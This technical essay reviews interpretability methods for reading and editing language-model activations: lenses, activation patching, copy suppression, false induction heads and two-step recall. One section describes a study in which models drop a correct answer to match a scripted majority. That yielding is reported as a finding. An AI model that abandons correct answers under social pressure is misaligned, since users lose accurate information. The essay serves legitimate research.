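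Qwen's tendency to answer "1" causes a related problem. Its errors are mostly on prompts where the right count is 2 or 3, and a layer that raises "1" after every prompt will widen the gap on all of them. The analysis leaves out the prompts where "1" is right, on which the same layer would help. A difference-in-differences like the one for negation would cancel this constant push. It would take the margin of "2" over "1" for a word with two p's and subtract the same margin for a word with one p. If the network computes the count and then suppresses it, this difference should rise in the middle layers and fall near the end.

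A simpler check is to decode all 10,000 prompts just before the final MLP, which gives the answers the model would produce without it. If accuracy there is well above 33 per cent, the MLP is overriding a usable answer.

### What patching adds

Activation patching gives better evidence because it compares two prompts. For example, Datta and colleagues paired "The number of a's in apple is" with a version that asks about "ada", which changes the answer from 1 to 2. They copied a component's state from the original run into the altered run and measured how much of the original preference returned:

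$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

A component that always pushes towards "1" does so in both runs, so copying its state from one run to the other changes nothing. A negative $R$ means the component's response to the original prompt works against the right count. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had an $R$ of about −10 to −15 per cent, which is the clearest sign of suppression in the study.

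The way Datta and colleagues average the scores may exaggerate this figure. They weight each score by its own size, so that many near-zero scores don't hide a strong effect. With nine scores of 0.01 and one of −0.5, the ordinary average is −0.04 but the weighted average is −0.42. A few prompts could therefore account for most of the head's result.

The head is also a poor match for the lens result. The paper places it in the final layer but labels it layer 32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers. The two analyses also use different prompts. The lens curves cover only prompts the model answered wrongly, while the patching analysis uses only prompts where the right count's logit is above the average of its rivals' logits. A prompt can meet both conditions, such as when the right count has a logit of 2 and its rivals have 3 and 0 (an average of 1.5), but many will meet only one.

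Llama's final MLP, the component behind the 7.5-point figure, still needs a direct test, such as replacing its output with its average output over many prompts and checking whether accuracy rises. Datta and colleagues did not try any repairs.

### A count the output layer barely reads

A probe can find a count that the model never outputs, even if no component suppresses that count. Garcia (2026) argues for this explanation in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, using questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. When the choice was limited to the nine digits, Qwen3-8B chose the right one 13.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

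Garcia's probe is a linear regression that predicts the count as a number. $R^2$ measures its fit as the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions explain. At the end of the prompt, $R^2$ was already 0.993 in an early layer. The predictions were off by 0.18 on average, and rounding them gave the right count 96 per cent of the time.

To see how a count can be present but have no effect on the answer, suppose that each additional cat moves the final state by one unit along a direction $u$. Ignoring normalisation, a count of $c$ gives digit $k$ the logit

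$$z_k = w_k\cdot h_0 + c\,(w_k\cdot u),$$

where $w_k$ is the digit's row in the unembedding and $h_0$ is the rest of the state. If every digit's row is at right angles to $u$, the last term is zero and the count has no effect on any digit's score. To read the count out, the rows must respond to $u$ by different amounts. Logits of $kc - k^2/2$ would work, because they equal $c^2/2 - (c-k)^2/2$ and are therefore highest for the digit nearest to $c$.

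Garcia compared the probe directions with the rows for number tokens. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions, so the rows were almost at right angles to the probe. However, a regression's weights point in the direction that best separates the count from everything else in the state, which may differ from the direction the state moves as the count rises. Garcia also measured that movement, using differences between average states, and found a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random level but only a third of the 0.115 for a probe that predicts the model's own next token. The output layer therefore seems to read the count, but only weakly.

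#### Suppressed or never translated?

Under both explanations, probes should find the count, but the decoded curves and the repairs that work should differ.

| | Late layers suppress the count | The count is never translated into digit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded score of the right count | Rises, then falls near the output | Stays low throughout |
| Prompts answered wrongly | The right count often leads in middle layers | The right count rarely leads at any layer |
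| Repair | Remove or weaken the suppressing part | Train a new route from the count to the digits |

Garcia's curves fit the second explanation better. At the end of the prompt, the logit lens ranked the right number first on 41.6 per cent of prompts at the peak, in layer 26, and on 38.6 per cent in the final layer. The drop is small, and choosing the best of 36 layers exaggerates the peak. The right number ranked first in an average of 15.5 layers on prompts that Qwen answered correctly, but in only 2.4 on prompts it answered wrongly, so the late layers usually had no lead to remove.

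Garcia also tried a version of the tuned lens, which performed at chance. This result is little evidence for or against either explanation, because a map trained to reproduce the last state will also reproduce that state's failure to favour the right digit.

The first repair retrained only the unembedding rows for the nine digits and raised accuracy from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent. These rows act as a probe on the final state, so the result shows that much of the count is still present there. On a letter-counting task, the same repair raised accuracy from 49.3 to 98.0 per cent, so no late layer in Qwen3-8B had erased the letter count. A late component could still have lowered the right digit's score without erasing the count, and the smaller models in the letter-counting study may behave differently.

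With the retrained rows, Qwen scored 0 per cent when generating text freely, because it began with words such as "Let's see" instead of a digit. Garcia's second repair used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network's frozen weights. With LoRA on the attention layers, the model scored 83.1 per cent when generating freely on a mix of counting and addition tasks. Garcia concludes that attention was failing to route the count to the output.

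The comparison with other parts of the network weakens this conclusion. In a single training run on entity counting, LoRA on the MLPs reached 96 per cent, while LoRA on the attention layers reached 63.5 per cent. Training can also add a computation the network lacked, so a successful repair doesn't show which part caused the error.

### False examples and the critical layer

The idea that late layers can spoil a right answer is older than the counting studies. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to classify. In the main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version of the task, all the vegetables might be labelled "sport".

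Wrong labels in the examples lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 28 percentage points compared with correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, the model's errors increasingly matched the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then decoded every layer with the logit lens. They counted a two-class answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median over the dataset. This cancels any constant preference for one label, whether from the model or the lens. They also included every prompt, whatever the model finally answered, which avoids the selection problem of the probability gap.

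In early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. The two then diverged at the "critical layer", defined as the layer where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. After that layer, accuracy kept improving with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. The evidence that the change was sudden is that the curves stay close together beforehand, since a gap that grew evenly through the network would also reach half its final size at layer 14. In Pythia-6.9B, the critical layer was layer 9.

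#### Removing the late attention heads

Halawi and colleagues then set the outputs of different late components to zero. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over 14 datasets when the examples have wrong labels. Standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points.

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
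| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing whole layers, and reduced performance by only about one point when the examples were correct. This is good evidence that those heads caused much of the damage. The effect was smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, so the intervention does not support the same explanation for every model.

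Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier case that resembles the current one and copies what followed it. When the new item was "beet", a false induction head attended to the wrong labels that had followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers chose the five strongest such heads in GPT-J using only the toy task. Setting them to zero closed an average of 39 per cent of the accuracy gap across the 14 real datasets.

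These heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. A preference curve can therefore show the right answer fading because the wrong answer's logit is rising, even if no component lowers the right answer's logit.

#### Is the right answer an intermediate step?

When the examples use wrong labels, a network could match them by first classifying the item correctly and then translating the class into the label the examples use. The right answer would then lead in the middle layers because the next step depends on it, so its later fading doesn't by itself show that the model discards a correct answer.

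*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, so the model has to add the numbers and then add one. It relates the heads involved to false induction heads and argues that models handle both this task and false examples in two steps, with the second using the result of the first. It also found two further groups of heads that help process false examples. When an answer fades in this way, the model has already used it, so calling the change "overthinking" could be misleading.

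When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", accuracy at the middle layers was no longer above chance. The early advantage therefore depends on labels whose meanings the model already associates with the items. This control doesn't show whether later layers use the early answer or compete with it.

#### Later replications

The tuned lens shows the same pattern. Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose's group found it in other models, including a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

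Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested a more extreme case, in which all eight examples are labeled "cat" and the new item describes a dog. Under the logit lens, Llama-3.2-1B ranked "dog" above "cat" on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14 of 16. Liu concludes that the model encodes the right answer and then overrides it.

However, the middle-layer result may come from the lens. Liu scored only items whose right answer was "dog", so a lens that always favoured "dog" in those layers would also score 100 per cent. With a balanced mix of labels, accuracy likewise fell from about 100 per cent to 49, as it would if such a bias faded. Liu replies that comparing the two conditions controls for bias. It does so in later layers, where the conditions differ, but at layers 9 to 11 they do not differ, and the claim rests on the high score itself. Decoding items that describe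 cats at the same layers would show whether the lens is biased towards "dog".

Liu also patched attention outputs in Pythia-1B, copying those of three layers from a run on a prompt with correct labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 it had in the source run. The result shows that attention carries the influence of the examples, but the patching may not have released a suppressed answer. The source prompt contained the label "dog", so the patched outputs may have carried that label over.

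The components responsible also vary between models. *When Context Misleads* (2026) traced part of the effect of misleading examples in Qwen3-4B to MLP neurons in layers 33 to 35, whereas late MLPs hardly mattered in GPT-J.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains in unusual detail how one attention head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, lowers a token's score. Earlier work had labelled it a negative head because it consistently lowered the right answer's score on certain narrow tasks.

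One of their examples is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Components in earlier layers tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they raise "love". The head responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" in the text, and then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". In simplified form, its effect on a token $t$ from the text is

$$\Delta z_t \approx -\beta A_t,$$

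where $A_t$ is the head's attention to $t$, which grows as earlier layers predict $t$ more strongly, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

Suppose the only two candidates are "love", with a logit of 3, and "war", with a logit of 2. "War" then has a probability of 27 per cent. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the probability of "war" rises to 62 per cent, even though its own logit hasn't changed. The boosting score for this head would be zero, because it ignores negative logits.

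#### Testing the mechanism

McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7 per cent of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the state predicted a single word. For 95.7 per cent of words, it was the word itself.

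GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors. When the researchers replaced the predicted word's vector with the vector of a word in the text, the match was much weaker. This suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary text this mechanism covers. They removed everything the head does except lowering strongly predicted words that it attends to, and measured how far the model's output moved from normal, using the KL divergence. They compared this with the effect of replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

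$$\text{share explained} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

The result was 76.9 per cent, so copy suppression is the head's main role. However, the researchers could not predict exactly when or how strongly it would act.

#### Why a useful head can lower the right answer

On ordinary text, the head reduces the model's average error, partly by making the model less overconfident. But it can also work against a correct prediction. In one test sentence, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name John as the recipient. Other heads copy "John" to the output. Because "John" is strongly predicted and appears in the text, the negative heads lower its score, though not enough to change the answer.

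A negative contribution on one task is therefore not evidence that a component is faulty, and removing the component could make other predictions worse. This also applies to the negative components in letter counting, though copy suppression is unlikely to explain them, since the right digit doesn't normally appear in the prompt.

Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. If researchers remove the heads that copy "John", the negative heads have less to suppress, so the score for "John" falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to two such negative heads. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models.

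#### How suppression develops in training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows a related kind of head through the training of Pythia models. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Here the head helps by suppressing "John", the wrong answer.

After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on 32 per cent of prompts, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the right name's logit rose by 0.80 relative to the wrong name's. The head that would later suppress the repeated name gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second mention at this stage, compared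 with 93 per cent by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the fully trained head's weights into the early model. The logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and the model now chose the right name on 69 per cent of prompts. This closed 35 per cent of the gap to the fully trained model, compared with 68 and 41 per cent in two larger models. The missing suppression was therefore a substantial cause of the early errors, but other parts of the network also had to develop before the model reached its final accuracy.

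## Two-step questions: when a readable word is not the one the model uses

Some questions depend on a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it may have memorised which capital goes with Dallas. Decoding "Texas" from the middle layers with a lens does not show that the model took the two steps, since the word's close association with Dallas may be enough to make it readable.

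*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model with 34 layers. MicroLens is a viewer that shows the top decoded word at every layer and position of a prompt. Users can edit the model's state at any of these points and rerun the layers above it. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, where the middle step is a country. In most of its errors, it gave the middle step as the answer, such as "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa. The results below cover only the questions it got right.

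### Where "Texas" is readable

At the city's position, the correct state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. For countries, the layers were 15 for the J-lens and 24 for the logit lens. As a control, the researchers tracked a state from another question, such as California when the city was Dallas, and it never entered either lens's top five at that position.

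The logit lens is unlikely to show "Texas" at "Dallas" because the next word is "is". The J-lens also picks up words the model may say later.

"Texas" is also readable at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. There the J-lens first read the state at a median of layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. The state came first in 92 per cent of US questions, as it would if the model took two steps in order. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 per cent of questions, which looks more like a memorised link between city and capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that shallow layers already recall facts needed for later steps, and that the model then selects an answer from those facts. On this alternative account, the order in which words become readable is weak evidence of the order of the reasoning.

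### Swapping Texas for California

To test whether the model uses "Texas", Zahedi and colleagues replaced it with "California" inside a single state and let the remaining layers run. Let $\hat d_{\text{Texas}}$ and $\hat d_{\text{California}}$ be directions of length one for the two words, and let $c = h\cdot\hat d_{\text{Texas}}$ measure how much "Texas" the state $h$ contains. The edited state is

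$$h' = h + s\,|c|\,\hat d_{\text{California}} - c\,\hat d_{\text{Texas}}.$$

The last term removes that amount of "Texas", and the middle term adds $s$ times as much "California". The logit lens uses a word's row of the unembedding as the word's direction, while the J-lens uses that row mapped back to the layer by the average Jacobian.

Suppose the state contains 3 units of "Texas" and $s$ is 4, the strength used for these questions. The edit removes the 3 units and adds 4 × 3 = 12 units of "California". If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.25, the added vector brings back 12 × 0.25 = 3 units of "Texas". The state then contains as much "Texas" as before, but more "California" than "Texas". A strong swap can therefore work by outweighing the old word without removing it.

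Swapping the state at the city's position with J-lens directions, at layer 21, produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 US pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 100). For cities outside the US, swapping the country at layer 18 produced the new country's capital in 98 per cent of pairs. Random edits never produced the new capital. Swapping the city, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked in only 65 per cent of US pairs and 85 per cent of the others, which suggests that later layers use the state or country rather than the city's name. This is also evidence against the memorised link that the readings had suggested for cities outside the US.

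### The handoff

The second experiment shows when the city's position stops mattering. Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question about Oakland, for which the answer is Sacramento, and saved the states. They then reran the Dallas question, replacing one state with the Oakland state from the same layer and position. This is ordinary activation patching, which transfers everything the model had computed at that position.

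| Edit | At the city's position | At the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state from the Oakland run | Changes the answer up to layer 24, not after | Changes the answer from layer 25, not before |
| Swap only the state or country | New capital in 92% (US) and 98% (elsewhere) | New capital in at most 8% (US) and 22% (elsewhere) |

The answer depends on the city's position up to layer 24 and on the last position from layer 25, a change Zahedi and colleagues call the handoff. By then, attention has carried the necessary information to the last position, and changing it at the city's position no longer has any effect.

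The swap at the last position almost always failed, even though "Texas" was the J-lens's top word there at layer 25. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the "Texas" at the city's position, not the one at the last position.

The successful swap is stronger evidence than the failed one. At the last position, anything added to the state can go straight to the output. J-lens and logit-lens directions also become more alike towards the top of the network, with an average cosine of 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.51 at layer 27. Adding a large amount of "California" at the last position therefore partly pushes the model to say "California", which could hide a smaller effect on the choice of capital. A cleaner test would remove "Texas" from that position without adding anything, and measure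 whether Austin becomes less likely relative to other capitals.

#### Why the heatmap looks the same

A heatmap of decoded words cannot distinguish these cases, because a lens reading depends only on the state and a fixed decoder. Whether the model uses "Texas" depends on how the answer would change if the state changed:

$$g = \frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{Sacramento}}-z_{\text{Austin}})}{\partial h}\cdot\big(\hat d_{\text{California}}-\hat d_{\text{Texas}}\big)$$

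This derivative is taken through all the later layers and positions on this prompt. Two states can both decode to "Texas" even when $g$ is large for one and near zero for the other. The J-lens averages derivatives over many prompts, so it cannot show that the handoff has already happened on this prompt.

On the Dallas question, the heatmap would mislead a reader who looked only at top words into looking for the middle step too late in the network. At the city's position, "Texas" is among the J-lens's top five words from layer 6, but the top word is still "Dallas". "Texas" first becomes the top word at layer 28, three layers after the point where changing the state at that position stops affecting the answer.

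#### Which direction suits which edit

The lens that reads a word earliest is not always the best one for writing that word into the model's activations. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction on prompts that give five examples and then a new item, such as "France", which the model should complete with "Paris".

The researchers pushed the last position towards a different capital to make the model output it. The logit-lens direction worked for at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7, but the J-lens direction reached that level only at layer 28. They then swapped France for Japan at the country's position to change what the model reasons from. At layer 20, the J-lens direction gave the new capital for 73 per cent of pairs, against 2 per cent for the logit-lens direction. The J-lens direction also did better on the Dallas questions and their counterparts elsewhere, where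 logit-lens swaps reached only 38 and 25 per cent.

Swaps also failed where the model clearly used the state. On antonyms and English–French translation, neither direction worked for more than 7 per cent of pairs, although copying the whole state worked for 80 to 88 per cent. The J-lens could not read most of these words at their own positions. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to words with many senses, whose effects differ between contexts and disappear in the average. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a state, especially where the lens cannot read the word.

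### The answer, or just the next word?

The same uncertainty arises when a model writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought) before answering. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked the eventual answer first somewhere in the prompt, before any reasoning, for 92 per cent of correctly answered one-fact questions and 43 per cent of questions combining two facts. A plausible wrong answer ranked first for at most 5 per cent. They made no edits in this experiment, so the early answer may not have influenced what followed.

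Once a model has begun reasoning, a decoded answer may just be the word it is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the upcoming word from the final answer by choosing moments when the two differ. Their main task was a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers. They took the model's state just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where the right one had not yet appeared. They trained two copies of the same small probe on these states, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer.

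In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right in 97 per cent of 353 cases, against 23 per cent for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second was right in 22 per cent, close to the 19 per cent expected by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87 and 24 per cent. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy rose from 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 86 per cent one token before.

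A weak probe could have missed the final answer, so Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the states. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, Qwen's accuracy rose to 32 per cent. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, though the model might represent its answer in some other form.

The pattern reversed on multiple-choice exam questions, where Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to read than the next option it mentioned. Probe accuracy was 63 percentage points above baseline for the final answer and 23 for the next option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent, so the probe was not just solving the questions itself. The model, the task and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues could not establish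 which change reversed the result.

They also tried to change the answer. One method moved the state in the direction that most affected the probe, but it changed none of 400 answers even in a check designed to succeed, so they drew no conclusion from it. They then replaced the state before one wrong candidate with the state before another. The next candidate named changed to match in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any edit. Han and colleagues point out that this method is almost guaranteed to change the next word, because the state just before a word has to contain what the model needs to write it.

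### Wrong answers with the right one readable

The difference between a readable answer and one the model uses is easy to see when the model answers wrongly, because it evidently did not give the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models 500 factual questions each and looked for the correct answer's first token in the layers between 40 and 90 per cent of depth. They counted it as readable if its highest score in those layers beat those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces for a question about someone's birthplace.

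The correct answer was readable under the logit lens in 23 to 42 per cent of failures, depending on the model. If the states contained nothing specific to the question, the correct answer would still beat eight decoys about 11 per cent of the time. A trained probe found the correct answer in 27 to 31 per cent of failures, while an identical probe trained on randomly chosen answers did so in 10 to 15 per cent. So the states contain some information about the correct answer, but chance would produce a good part of the logit lens's 23 to 42 per cent. The logit lens, a tuned lens and the trained probe agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures.

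Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final normalised state. Let $u$ be the unit direction of the correct token's unembedding row, and $T$ the median value of $h\cdot u$ when the model answers correctly. The edit is

$$h' = h + (T - h\cdot u)\,u.$$

The edit made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, compared with at most 0.6 per cent for random edits of the same size. Only 30 to 38 per cent of the full answers were then correct, because a model that starts with the right token can still continue with the wrong name.

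This recovery rate is weak evidence of what the model had computed. The edit raises the correct token's score directly, so it can succeed even if no earlier layer contained the answer. When Ruscio and Thompson matched failures with a readable answer to failures without one that had similar final margins, the edit repaired those with a readable answer 7 to 16 percentage points less often in all eight models, although the difference was distinguishable from zero in only five.

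A test at an earlier layer is more informative. Removing the correct answer's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered the answer's final score relative to the winning token by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing random directions changed it by less than 0.1. The readable signal therefore seems to reach the output but is too weak to make the correct answer the top token. Ruscio and Thompson treat this result as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records.

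An earlier version of the paper applied the lens incorrectly, normalising a final state that the software had already normalised. The decoded scores matched the model's top token on only 16 to 88 per cent of test questions, compared with 96 to 100 per cent after the correction. The earlier version reported that the edit almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. In the revised experiments the edit worked in 91 per cent of failures, and Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that the models fall into two distinct groups. Anyone using a logit lens can catch this error by decoding the last layer and comparing the result with the model's real output.

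### Giving in to a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for the middle step of a two-step question after a model had abandoned its answer. The model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", correctly giving Madrid. Three scripted participants then all say Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy. If "Spain" is still readable when the model says "Rome", some of the original reasoning remains.

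Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They measured how often the original middle step ranked among the J-lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. In a second experiment they hid the model's first answer, in case the model was working backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain". The table covers only cases where the model changed its answer under pressure. The last column shows how often the original answer returned when they added the middle step's J-lens direction to the state.

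| Model | Middle step above control, first answer visible | First answer hidden | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85 points | 43 points | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 points | 29 points | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 24 points | 37 points | At most 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 points | 25 points | 0% |

The middle step remained readable in all four models when the first answer was hidden, so the models can derive it from the question alone. The logit lens detected much less of it, at most 6 points in the first experiment. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the effect fell to 12 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models.

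Adding the middle step restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. Adding an unrelated place did so in 8 and 9 per cent of cases, and for the larger Qwen model the confidence intervals for the two edits meet. The result suggests that these models can still get from "Spain" to "Madrid" if the signal for "Spain" is strong enough, but it doesn't show that the weaker existing signal was affecting their answers. In Gemma, the middle step was about as readable as in the larger Qwen model, but adding more of it had no effect.

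A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told the models which answer to give regardless of what they believed, the reading for the original middle step fell to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 4 in the others. These models had not been persuaded of anything, but a model that has been told what to say does not have to work through the question. Llama's reading of 3 points is therefore not evidence that it had accepted the majority's view.

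### What an intervention must show

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a component matters from the claim that it plays a particular role. In an example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, which made the region seem more important to singing than it is.

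The claim that a layer is where the answer is decided should pass three tests. First, the edit should isolate the layer. As with the forbidden words, a copied state contains the work of every earlier layer, so testing layer 25 means replacing only what that layer adds. Second, the edit should produce the specific answer that the explanation predicts. Turning "Austin" into "Sacramento" is good evidence, while turning it into nonsense shows only that the edit did damage. Third, editing the evidence should change the answer when done before the layer but not after it. The handoff passes this third test, but attention may only be moving information there, and the model may choose the capital earlier or later.

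Another control is to copy a state that should not change the answer. For example, copying the state for Houston should leave the answer as Austin, since Houston is also in Texas. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports such a test on chains of ten facts. States containing a different intermediate entity redirected the final answer in 77 to 98 per cent of cases. States containing the same entity, but reached through different earlier facts, left the answer unchanged in at least 98 per cent of cases. The later steps evidently depend on the entity and hardly at all on how the model reached it.

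*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) applies the same logic to attention heads. A head that carries the middle step should matter when the model has to work out the country, but not when the question already names it. This requirement filters out heads that help with every question about capitals.

A model can state a fact correctly and still not use it in a second step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studied models that researchers had fine-tuned on a changed fact, such as a new country of citizenship. The models could name the new country, but in two-step questions the state at layer 24 was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 per cent of cases, up from 23 per cent before training. A training method that made the state resemble the model's usual representation of the new country raised this to 100 per cent. Restoring the old country's state then cut accuracy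 on two-step questions from just over 50 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent, which confirms that the second step uses that state.

#### When an edit has no effect

A probe can find a direction that works well for reading a variable but not for changing it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models at eight points in their training. The probes separated the two classes almost perfectly from the first checkpoint onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of adding the probe's direction to the state was indistinguishable from that of adding random directions. The network might not use the variable, or it might use it along a different direction. An edit known to work at the same place, such as copying the whole state, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

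#### When an edit creates the effect

The opposite problem is an edit that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the states in two runs, and $w$ the gradient of the answer's log-odds with respect to the state. For small changes, copying the whole state shifts the log-odds by $w\cdot\Delta$. Copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ shifts them by

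$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Suppose the state has two numbers. Only the first differs between the runs, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$. Later layers use only the second, so $w = (0, 1)$. Copying the whole state therefore has no effect on the answer. But if $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the edit adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state, which changes the second number and moves the log-odds by 0.5, even though that number is the same in both runs.

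*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and a test for it, which removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and repeats the edit. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). The runs don't differ along that direction, so the repeated edit has no effect.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that such excess effects are common when researchers train the direction to change the answer as much as possible. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a positive and a negative film review. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state produced 10 per cent of the effect of switching reviews, while a trained direction produced 86 per cent. Most of the excess disappeared when they held later attention patterns fixed, so the edit had mainly worked by drawing attention to a position that the model otherwise largely ignored. Across six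 models, copying the whole state had no reliable effect at 4,630 combinations of layer and position, but the trained direction had one at 4,300 of them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting every learned edit beside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. The Dallas swap does well on this comparison. It succeeded about as often as copying the whole state, and its directions come from an average over general text rather than from training on the answers. However, two edits that both work on nearly every question have similar success rates even if one shifts the log-odds much further. At a strength of 4, the Dallas swap could plausibly shift them much further than copying the whole state does, and comparing the two shifts at layer 21 would show whether it does.
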